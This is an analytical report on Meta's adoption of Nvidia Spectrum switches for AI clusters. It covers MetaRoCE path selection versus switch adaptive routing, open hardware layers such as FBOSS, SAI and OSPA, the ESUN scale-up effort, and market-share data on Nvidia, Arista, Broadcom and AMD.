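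Microwave Journal's *Broadcom Introduces Industry's First 800G AI Ethernet NIC* describes hardware that already supports Ultra Ethernet, Broadcom's Thor Ultra, a network card that works with any maker's switches. AMD's *Next Gen Networking Transport for Large Scale AI Training* explains that MRC also takes its congestion control from the Ultra Ethernet specification.

The amount of congestion state affects the cost of the card. A Spectrum-X card with four planes needs 1,024 congestion records to communicate with 256 others. A MetaRoCE card with 32 paths to each destination would need 8,192 windows and delay estimates, and the 256-bit records alone would take up 262 kilobytes. Khashab and colleagues argue for keeping as little state in the card as possible, so that it can settle on the right plane and rate quickly. MetaRoCE's extra state gives the card more precise information about where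 the congestion is.

### Should the card or the switch choose the path?

Meta's engineers sum up their case as "The fabric sees packets, but the NIC sees intent." A switch handles each packet separately, but the network card (NIC) has information about the whole transfer, including how much data is left and which packets have arrived. The NIC also measures the entire path, while a leaf switch measures only its own queues.

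Meta also wants a transport that works in many kinds of network. MetaRoCE needs only ECMP and congestion marking from the switches, which nearly all data-center switches support, so it can run in rented clusters where Meta doesn't control their configuration. The program for @Scale's *Networking 2026* (2026) connects the protocol to the multiplane Flattened Planar Fabric and says that moving control into the network card lets Meta choose a cheaper network layout.

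Oracle makes a similar argument for its multiplane network, saying that it gives the network cards "full control" so that balancing traffic doesn't rely on guesswork in the network. Oracle is also a Spectrum-X customer, so a company can buy Nvidia's networking equipment without adopting Nvidia's view of where control belongs.

Nvidia's first objection is that the card gets its information too late. Khashab and colleagues simulated a switch that sent each packet to the shortest of 256 queues, based on measurements of varying age. Queues stayed short when the delay was 100 nanoseconds. At 1 microsecond they were almost five times as long, and by 2.5 microseconds the switch did no better than choosing at random. Queues of that length add about 20 microseconds to the slowest packets. Meta's 22-microsecond round trip is almost nine times the delay at which the measurements became useless.

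This is a strong argument against using a card to react to every short queue. But a card can also prevent many queues by spreading packets evenly, which doesn't require fresh measurements. In McClure and colleagues' simulations of an all-to-all without failures, this worked about as well as adaptive routing.

MetaRoCE can't spread packets quite that evenly, because ECMP can still put two of its paths on the same uplink. MetaRoCE can correct this by changing windows and port numbers, but it needs at least a round trip to detect the problem. Long transfers last long enough to benefit from the correction, but the first burst of a collective may be over before MetaRoCE detects the problem.

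The speed argument is weaker for broken links. Nvidia itself offers MRC, in which the network card chooses the paths, and says in a blog post that MRC reroutes traffic around a failed path within microseconds. Much of the paper's criticism of slow endpoints applies to software running on the server, whereas MRC and MetaRoCE do this work in the network card.

*Spritz* (Bonato, Kubicek and colleagues, 2026) also found that senders can choose good paths using congestion marks, trimmed packets and timeouts. In simulations with over 1,000 endpoints, transfers finished up to 1.8 times as fast as with the other methods tested. However, the simulations used Dragonfly and Slim Fly networks, which are laid out differently from Meta's.

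### Nvidia's test of combined control

Nvidia's second objection is that a card can become unstable if it uses the same mechanism to choose paths and to control congestion. If a short queue on one path raises the round-trip time, the card could wrongly treat the delay as congestion at the destination and slow down on every plane, or it could move traffic off a healthy plane. When many cards move traffic at once, they can overload the next plane and then move back.

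To test this, Khashab and colleagues compared Spectrum-X with what they call entropy-based source routing, in which the network card puts a number in each packet that determines its plane and its path within that plane. They ran four all-to-alls at once on 32 servers, with NVLink turned off to force all the traffic onto the Ethernet network. Spectrum-X reached about 92 gigabytes per second. With source routing, throughput for messages larger than 256 megabytes varied between 55 and 80 gigabytes per second, which is 13 to 40 percent lower than with Spectrum-X.

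Nvidia blames the swings on conflicting control loops. In its version of source routing, the card could not use its combined congestion state to decide separately whether to change planes or change paths within a plane. But Nvidia built both versions and gave few details of the one that performed worse. It did not report how many paths each card used, how the card changed them or how it set its sending rate.

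MetaRoCE has some of the same features. The network card chooses both the plane and the path, and it uses congestion marks and round-trip times to set how much traffic each path gets. Each path's window therefore helps with both load balancing and congestion control. Many cards could still react to the same congestion at the same time.

MetaRoCE, though, has a separate window for each path, so congestion on one path doesn't have to slow the others. The receiver also sends each sender a message with its fair share, which is a separate signal for when the destination is the bottleneck. Nvidia's criticism of a single loop with no information about individual paths therefore applies more to Ultra Ethernet than to MetaRoCE.

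The paper is unclear about how much this difference matters. Its main text attributes the problem to combined congestion state, but its summary describes what seems to be the same test as comparing state "per-plane vs. per-path", which sounds more like MetaRoCE. The summary also lists about 180 gigabytes per second for Spectrum-X. That is almost twice what an 800-gigabit card can send, so the figure may count traffic in both directions.

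MRC's results suggest that source routing isn't always unstable. Each of its path numbers also identifies a specific path on a specific plane, and Araujo and colleagues write that the card keeps only a few bits about each path's health. Yet MRC ran at close to full speed when 42,000 GPUs exchanged data with their neighbors. Four competing all-to-alls are a harder test, so MRC's result doesn't disprove Nvidia's. Nvidia's experiment is a good reason to test MetaRoCE with several collectives at once, but it doesn't show how MetaRoCE would perform.

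### MetaRoCE on Nvidia's cards and switches

Meta has publicly named only AMD's cards for MetaRoCE. Srinivasan and colleagues say that other vendors, which they do not name, are working on their own versions. Nvidia could be one, since it says its cards can run custom transports. Gilad Shainer of Nvidia, a co-author of the Spectrum-X paper, said in ZK Research's *Nvidia's MRC* that he expected large AI companies to tune transports to their own workloads and did not expect a single winner.

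MetaRoCE may not run on the ConnectX-7 cards in Prometheus's GB200 systems. UCCL, a project that develops communication software for GPUs, says that MRC runs only on very recent cards, including Nvidia's ConnectX-8, and MetaRoCE may have similar requirements. Meta is more likely to use it on the ConnectX-9 cards in the Vera Rubin systems, but neither Meta nor Nvidia has announced this.

Spectrum switches should be able to carry MetaRoCE traffic, because they support ECMP and congestion marking. Meta would probably want to turn off adaptive routing for that traffic. If a switch sent packets 7 and 11 from the example over different uplinks, 11 could arrive first, and the receiver would wrongly treat 7 as lost. The Russian technology site ServerNews (2026) reports that switch-based spraying doesn't interfere with MetaRoCE, so the protocol may be able to handle packets that arrive out of order,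 for example by waiting longer before it resends one.

With adaptive routing off, Meta would still get a fast switch chip and another supplier. It could also keep adaptive routing on for clusters that use standard RoCE or Nvidia's transport, if their network cards accept packets out of order. A Spectrum switch can stop using its own broken links much sooner than a network card could detect the fault. But Nvidia describes this feature as part of adaptive routing, so it may be slower for traffic that uses ordinary ECMP.

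The switch's measurements would be useful with any transport. Khashab and colleagues describe histograms that record a port's bandwidth microsecond by microsecond. When one server is slow, the healthy ones alternate between sending at full speed and waiting, while the slow one's bandwidth varies without reaching the maximum. Engineers can use this pattern to find the slow server even if the fault is outside the network. In one case, similar measurements led them to a background program that was taking resources from a training job. Meta would need FBOSS to collect this data from the chip.

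## How open the arrangement is and how far it ties Meta to Nvidia

Meta publishes many of its switch designs and much of its switch software, but it buys chips from companies that keep their designs secret. How far the agreement ties Meta to Nvidia depends on what else Meta would have to replace if it stopped buying Nvidia's chips.

### Why Meta publishes its hardware designs

Meta has shared data-center designs since it co-founded OCP in 2011. OCP took up network switches to give buyers more choice, more flexibility and lower costs, according to eWeek's *Facebook-Led Open Compute Project Eyes 4 Network Specs*. Intel contributed a specification for a complete switch, including the processor, power, cooling and case. Broadcom offered one that used its own Trident II chip, so other manufacturers could build the switch but would have to buy the chip from Broadcom. Minipack3N likewise combines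 an open switch design with a closed chip.

In October 2025 Meta said that open hardware lets it separate data-center equipment into components, which makes its systems more flexible, scalable and efficient. It can then change a chip or an optical module without buying a whole new system from one vendor. In 2021 Meta also stressed working with both new and long-standing vendors.

A more practical benefit, according to The Next Platform, is that Meta can line up alternative suppliers. If one vendor's chip is late or in short supply, Meta can buy another's and keep its software.

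A second supplier also helps Meta keep prices down. Suppose Meta needs 5,000 switches, and adapting FBOSS to a new chip costs $50 million. A supplier with no ready competitor could charge up to $10,000 more per switch before Meta would save money by changing suppliers. If FBOSS already runs on both chips, a much smaller price difference would justify the change.

### Open and closed layers

| Layer | How open it is | Who controls it |
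| --- | --- | --- |
| Rack | Public standard | OCP |
| Board and box | Public requirements, with designs contributed to OCP | Meta |
| Switch chip | Closed | Nvidia |
| SDK and SAI library | Available under license | Nvidia |
| SAI | Public standard that allows vendors' extensions | OCP |
| FBOSS | Public code | Meta |
| Transport protocol | Public for standard RoCE and MetaRoCE, partly described for Nvidia's own | Depends on the protocol |
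| Network card | Closed for Nvidia's cards | Nvidia |

Meta publishes its requirements for how a switch must fit into its data centers. They include OCP's Open Rack v3, in which shelves of power supplies in each rack take in three-phase alternating current. A separate Meta document covers the inside of the switch, including the processor module, fans, sensors and optics. Manufacturers have to meet both sets of requirements.

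In 2025 Meta also said it was contributing its new switch platforms to OCP. Another company could therefore build a switch like Minipack3N, provided Nvidia sold it the chips and licensed the software.

Dell, Big Switch Networks, Microsoft and Mellanox submitted SAI to OCP in March 2015, according to Internet News' *Switch Abstraction Interface Specification Lands a Open Compute Project* (2015). Nvidia later bought Mellanox, so its networking business helped create the standard that now makes Nvidia's chips easier to replace. Microsoft promised in *Switch Abstraction Interface (SAI) officially accepted by the Open Compute Project (OCP)* that software could program several chips "without any changes", but FBOSS still contains some code for particular chips.

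The closed layers are in the middle of the switch. Meta's engineers have presumably signed the license for Nvidia's SDK and SAI library, so they may be able to find a bug in the code, but they would probably still depend on Nvidia to fix it in the official version.

Meta also has its own network chip, FBNIC. Meta (2024) said it can serve up to four servers at once through up to four 100-gigabit ports. The Linux kernel has included its driver since version 6.11, and Marvell designed the card module, which is now an OCP contribution. But Meta did not list RDMA among FBNIC's main features, and Nvidia's ConnectX-8 has twice the bandwidth. FBNIC is useful for ordinary servers, but it probably couldn't replace Nvidia's cards in a large GPU cluster.

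### The case that Nvidia is one more supplier

On this view, the agreement is a good example of Meta's policy. Minipack3N uses the same system design as the Broadcom-based Minipack3, IceCube comes in Broadcom and Nvidia versions, and all run FBOSS. If Nvidia raised its prices or delivered late, Meta could order more Broadcom-based switches for its next cluster.

The agreement also makes Meta less dependent on Broadcom. Every switch chip Meta has named for the Disaggregated Scheduled Fabric and for backend aggregation comes from Broadcom, so Broadcom seems to be the switching supplier Meta would find hardest to replace. Buying from Nvidia gives Meta more bargaining power with Broadcom.

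This is a strong argument for new purchases, but it doesn't apply to switches already in use. Meta can't swap a Spectrum chip for a Tomahawk in an installed switch, because the two need different boards. It would have to replace the whole switch, although it could keep the rack and probably many of the optical modules.

Meta would probably also avoid mixing chips from different suppliers freely within one network, because they balance traffic and handle congestion differently. It would instead choose a supplier for each cluster. The planes of a multiplane network share no switches, so Meta could in principle use Nvidia's chips in some planes and Broadcom's in others. This would also keep a fault in one company's software from stopping every plane, but the network cards would have to work with planes that behave differently.

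### Differences between chips

Two chips can support the same SAI calls and still perform differently, because their buffers, port speeds and routing features vary. Engineers have to tune each chip, so moving to another company's chip could mean repeating much of that work, even if FBOSS started without trouble on the new switch.

Adaptive routing is the hardest feature to carry over between vendors' chips. If Meta used it on Spectrum through an Nvidia extension to SAI, FBOSS would need different code for the equivalent feature on a Broadcom or Cisco chip. Meta has worked with vendors and OCP to add support for its newer fabrics and "enhanced routing schemes" to SAI itself. If that support covers adaptive routing on all three companies' chips, Meta will need less chip-specific code. The results could still differ, because each chip has its own logic for routing individual packets.

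Meta can make Spectrum chips easier to replace by using only features that nearly every chip has, as MetaRoCE does. But it would then be paying for features that distinguish Spectrum from its competitors, such as adaptive routing, without using them.

Closed vendor software is a weaker objection to the Nvidia deal in particular because Broadcom and Cisco also supply their own SDKs and SAI libraries. Choosing Broadcom instead would leave Meta similarly dependent on a different company.

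### Network cards and GPUs

Meta's dependence on Nvidia grows as it uses more of Nvidia's products together:

| What Meta uses from Nvidia | What it would have to change to leave |
| --- | --- |
| Spectrum switches with ECMP and MetaRoCE | The switches |
| Spectrum switches with adaptive routing and other companies' cards | The switches and the routing settings, and possibly the transport |
| Spectrum switches and Nvidia's cards with Nvidia's transport | The switches, and either the cards or their transport |
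| GPUs joined by NVLink | The servers, the network inside each rack and some of the software that runs on the GPUs |

Customers can use Nvidia's cards without buying its switches, since the cards should also work well in Meta's Broadcom-based scheduled fabric. Relying on functions that Nvidia divides between its cards and switches, such as adaptive routing, would tie Meta more closely to Nvidia.

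The GPUs give Nvidia more influence than the switches do. Nvidia decides how many to sell to each customer, and it could offer better prices or earlier delivery to those that also buy its networking equipment. If a customer spends $5 on switches for every $100 on GPUs, a 2 percent discount on the GPUs saves $2, as much as a 40 percent discount on the switches. A competitor that sells only switches would struggle to match that.

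There is no public evidence that Nvidia has offered Meta such terms, although the companies keep their prices secret. Nvidia's $3 billion investment in Meta gives them another shared interest, but as far as is publicly known, it doesn't commit Meta to buying any particular switch.

Meta's purchases are the best evidence that Nvidia does not force it to buy GPUs and networking together. Meta connects Nvidia GPUs to networks with Broadcom chips, and it is building a Broadcom version of IceCube just as the Vera Rubin systems arrive. Nvidia may still have an advantage when Meta chooses switches for those systems, even without offering a discount, because Nvidia designed and tested the machines, cards and switches together.

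### Nvidia's answer

Nvidia says Spectrum-X is open because it uses standard Ethernet protocols, supports RoCE and runs several network operating systems. Analysts Dave Vellante and Bob Laliberte discussed this claim with Gilad Shainer, Nvidia's senior vice president of networking, in SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia’s AI networking moat is real* (2026). The analysts agreed that the claim "has substance" but thought it did not settle whether Spectrum-X locks customers in.

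They objected that a customer should judge openness by the whole system. They considered Nvidia well ahead of its competitors and attributed its lead to how closely its GPUs, network cards, switches, software and racks fit together. A customer can replace one part and still follow every standard, but it may lose some of the performance it paid for. Shainer's own argument is consistent with this, since he contends that a company that doesn't engineer the network as part of the computer has built only a "server farm".

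Nvidia's answer is more convincing for Meta than for most customers. Meta has its own network operating system, transport protocol and board designs, so it can use the open interfaces that Nvidia offers. A company without these would be more likely to buy the complete platform and find it harder to separate the parts later.

Nvidia is also involved in several open projects. It took part in SAI, and according to Narcisi (2026), in *OCP 2026*, it plans to develop an open optics specification with Cisco. The specification could make it easier to buy optical parts from different companies, but it would not make the switch chip open.

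### The Open Switch Platform Architecture

SAI hides many differences between switch chips, but not differences in the surrounding hardware. Two manufacturers can build switches with the same chip and still connect the fans, sensors and power controls differently. The operating system then treats the switches as unrelated devices, and engineers have to write or configure support for each one.

Meta, Microsoft and Alibaba started the Open Switch Platform Architecture (OSPA) within OCP to solve this problem. Telecompaper's *OCP embarks on effort to standardise switch platform layer* describes it as a vendor-neutral alternative to proprietary platform layers. Nine other companies have contributed, including Nvidia, Cisco, Arista and two companies that build switches for Meta, Accton and Celestica.

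林 (2026), in *Meta・MS・アリババが主導するスイッチ標準「OSPA」とは何か*, lists the seven areas that the specification covers:

- power management
- access to the hardware
- the inventory of parts
- monitoring and control of conditions such as temperature
- firmware updates and recovery
- debugging
- security.

In many existing switches, a separate chip called the baseboard management controller does much of this work. OSPA moves most of it to the switch's main processor, which runs the network operating system, and leaves the controller only a few essential jobs, such as controlling power, responding to coolant leaks and restarting a processor that has frozen.

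The specification also gives the operating system one way to reach sensors and other small devices on the board, which at present use several kinds of slow connection. OSPA puts these connections behind a single programmable chip, which connects to the processor over PCIe, the usual link for fast devices inside a computer. The operating system finds the devices through a standard tree of components, and engineers can update firmware with ordinary Linux tools.

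If Accton and another manufacturer each built a switch with a Spectrum-6 chip, FBOSS could use OSPA to read the temperatures and control the fans in both through the same interface. Meta could then move orders between the manufacturers more quickly, and Microsoft could use the same switches with SONiC.

OSPA would therefore make it easier to replace Accton than to replace Nvidia. It doesn't cover packet forwarding, so FBOSS would still need Nvidia's SAI library for a Spectrum chip and Broadcom's for a Tomahawk. It would indirectly make replacing Nvidia easier, because engineers adding a new chip would have less work on the rest of the switch. The gain for Meta may be modest, since FBOSS already uses configuration files for much of the board.

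林 expects contract manufacturers to compete more on price because they will have fewer ways to distinguish their switches. Companies with their own brands, such as Nvidia and Arista, will have to follow the standard to win large cloud customers while keeping special features for other customers. These effects depend on whether buyers require OSPA. Sunkad and Baldonado reported in October 2026 that its supporters had submitted version 1.0 to OCP, and reviewers were still examining it later that month.

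### Ethernet for scale-up networks

Meta depends on Nvidia most inside the rack, because it can't replace an NVLink switch with one from Broadcom or Arista without also replacing the GPUs.

Ethernet for Scale-Up Networking (ESUN) is an OCP project to create an alternative for these short, very fast connections. It began in October 2025 with twelve companies, including Meta, AMD, Broadcom, Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia. The group is working on packet headers, error handling and ways to keep switches from losing data. It coordinates with the Ultra Ethernet Consortium and with IEEE, which maintains the Ethernet standard.

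If accelerators and switches from different companies follow the same rules, a customer could replace the switches in a rack and keep the accelerators. But ESUN concentrates on the switches and the format of the data they carry. It doesn't make a program written for Nvidia's GPUs run on another company's chip.

Meta is already using Ethernet this way with its own accelerators. Sunkad and Baldonado describe Tahan, a 51.2-terabit Ethernet switch for the MTIA 300 system. Each accelerator uses 6.4 terabits per second, so one Tahan has enough capacity for eight. Meta is also planning a rack with 72 accelerators and 102.4-terabit switch chips, which would need at least five such chips at the same speed per accelerator. Meta intends to move toward ESUN with later chips.

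Other companies are preparing products too. Cooney (2026) reported in *Arista steps up its Ethernet challenge to Nvidia’s AI scale-up networking fabric* that Arista introduced designs in October 2026 for complete racks that use ESUN inside the rack and Ethernet between racks. Its partners include Meta, AMD, Broadcom and Microsoft.

Although Nvidia is a member of ESUN, it could support Ethernet for some products and keep NVLink for its main GPU systems. For now, ESUN gives Meta a way to avoid depending on NVLink with MTIA and perhaps AMD chips, but not with the Vera Rubin systems it is buying.

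### Nvidia's share of the switch market

Meta's choice of supplier also depends on whether the competitors stay strong. The research firm IDC reported that in the first quarter of 2026 Nvidia became the largest vendor of data-center Ethernet switches by revenue. The figures below come from IDC's *NVIDIA Becomes #1 in Datacenter Ethernet Switching* (2026), except for Cisco's share, which follows from IDC's revenue figures:

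| Vendor | Share of data-center switch revenue | Growth in a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | 21.5 percent | 192.7 percent |
| Arista | 20.7 percent | 37.3 percent, including other Ethernet switches |
| Cisco | About 18 percent | 43.0 percent |

Nvidia's lead over Arista was only 0.8 percentage points, or about $80 million in a $10.0 billion market that quarter. Arista's sales rose, but it lost share because the data-center market grew faster, by 61 percent. Some of the market's growth came from higher prices. Morgan (2026), in *As Goes AI Compute, So Goes Ethernet Networking*, attributed a good part of the increase in Ethernet revenue to more expensive components, especially memory.

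IDC wrote that Nvidia had taken first place for the first time, which conflicts with IDC's earlier reports. For the second quarter of 2025, IDC (2025) had credited Nvidia with $2.3 billion, or 25.9 percent, of the data-center market, compared with Arista's 18.9 percent. The Next Platform's *Nvidia Takes The Commanding Lead In Datacenter Ethernet Switching* analyzed those figures at the time.

IDC appears to have revised its data since then, for reasons that are unclear. Growth of 192.7 percent to $2.1 billion means that Nvidia's revenue was about $0.72 billion in the first quarter of 2025, but IDC (2025) had reported $1.46 billion. IDC's total for the data-center market in that quarter also fell, from about $6.9 billion to $6.2 billion, and the change in Nvidia's figure could account for nearly all of that drop. If IDC also halved Nvidia's figure for the second quarter of 2025, Nvidia would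 have been behind Arista then, and 2026 would indeed be the first time it led.

#### Broadcom and the contract manufacturers

The ranking gives little information about Broadcom, which mainly sells chips to companies that build switches. *Nvidia GPU-network ecosystem tops data center Ethernet switches* (Liang, 2026) lists Arista, Cisco, Huawei and HPE as the traditional competitors and mentions Broadcom as a chip supplier. When Arista sells a switch with a Broadcom chip, the sale counts toward Arista's share.

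For the same reason, the ranking may not fully include Meta's purchases from Nvidia. Accton builds Minipack3N, so IDC could count it as a sale by a contract manufacturer even though Nvidia makes the chip. IDC's recent posts do not give the manufacturers' total, so Morgan estimated it by assuming their share had stayed about the same. Nvidia's 21.5 percent probably consists mostly of complete switches sold to other customers.

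Another research firm, Dell'Oro Group, ranks vendors in the narrower market for Ethernet networks that connect AI servers. For the first quarter of 2026, Dell'Oro Group (2026) ranked Celestica first, Nvidia close behind and Arista third. According to Digital IT News' *Dell'Oro Group Report* (2026), Arista would have been very close to both if the ranking had included its deferred revenue, which is money for sales it had not yet recorded as revenue. Cisco came fourth but gained the most market share.

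Celestica, which builds the Broadcom version of Minipack3 for Meta, ranked first among switch vendors in Dell'Oro's figures. That ranking and Arista's use of Broadcom chips suggest that Broadcom remained at least as important as Nvidia in AI networks, but the figures don't show which chip maker sold more.

The market has grown quickly since then. Dell'Oro Group's *AI Back-End Ethernet Sales More Than Double in 3Q2026* (2026) also reports that scale-up networks had entered volume production. DIGITIMES's *全球AI後端乙太網路交換器3Q26銷售額倍增 1.6T出貨破百萬埠* (2026) reports that shipments of 1.6-terabit ports passed one million that quarter. In a market growing this fast, Nvidia can gain share without reducing its competitors' sales.

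### Orders and investors' expectations

Arista's quarterly revenue first reached $3 billion in mid-2026 (Cooney, 2026, *Arista hits first $3B quarter as AI networking demand continues*). In the third quarter, it rose to $3.66 billion, 58.5 percent more than a year earlier (Pawar, 2026, *Arista Networks Q3 2026 Earnings*). These are actual sales, but they cover all of Arista's customers, so Meta could have bought less while others bought more.

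Investors valued Arista at $213.5 billion in early November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Arista Networks (ANET) positions itself as the backbone of agentic AI* (2026). That valuation reflects what they expect the company to earn over many years and is not evidence of how Meta divides its orders.

Meta's agreement with AMD is better evidence that it wants several suppliers. AMD (2026) announced on 24 February 2026, a week after the Nvidia announcement, that Meta would deploy up to 6 gigawatts of AMD GPUs over several generations. That is nearly six times the power that Epoch AI projects for the computing equipment at Meta's completed New Albany site. AMD expected to begin shipping the first gigawatt in the second half of 2026, with a custom GPU for Meta and AMD's own CPUs. The racks use the Helios design, which the two companies developed through OCP. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive,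 called the deal an important step "as we diversify our compute".

The 6 gigawatts in Meta's agreement with AMD is a maximum. AMD has given Meta a warrant, which is a right to buy shares on agreed terms, for up to 160 million AMD shares. The first part becomes available when AMD has shipped one gigawatt, and the rest follows as Meta's purchases approach six gigawatts. AMD's share price also has to reach certain levels, and Meta has to meet technical and commercial conditions. Meta therefore has a financial reason to keep buying from AMD, which makes it less likely that Nvidia will become its only GPU supplier.

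Meta has not announced which switches the AMD clusters will use. It could connect them with Spectrum switches running FBOSS, using MetaRoCE on AMD's network cards. This would be the clearest case of Nvidia acting as an ordinary chip supplier.
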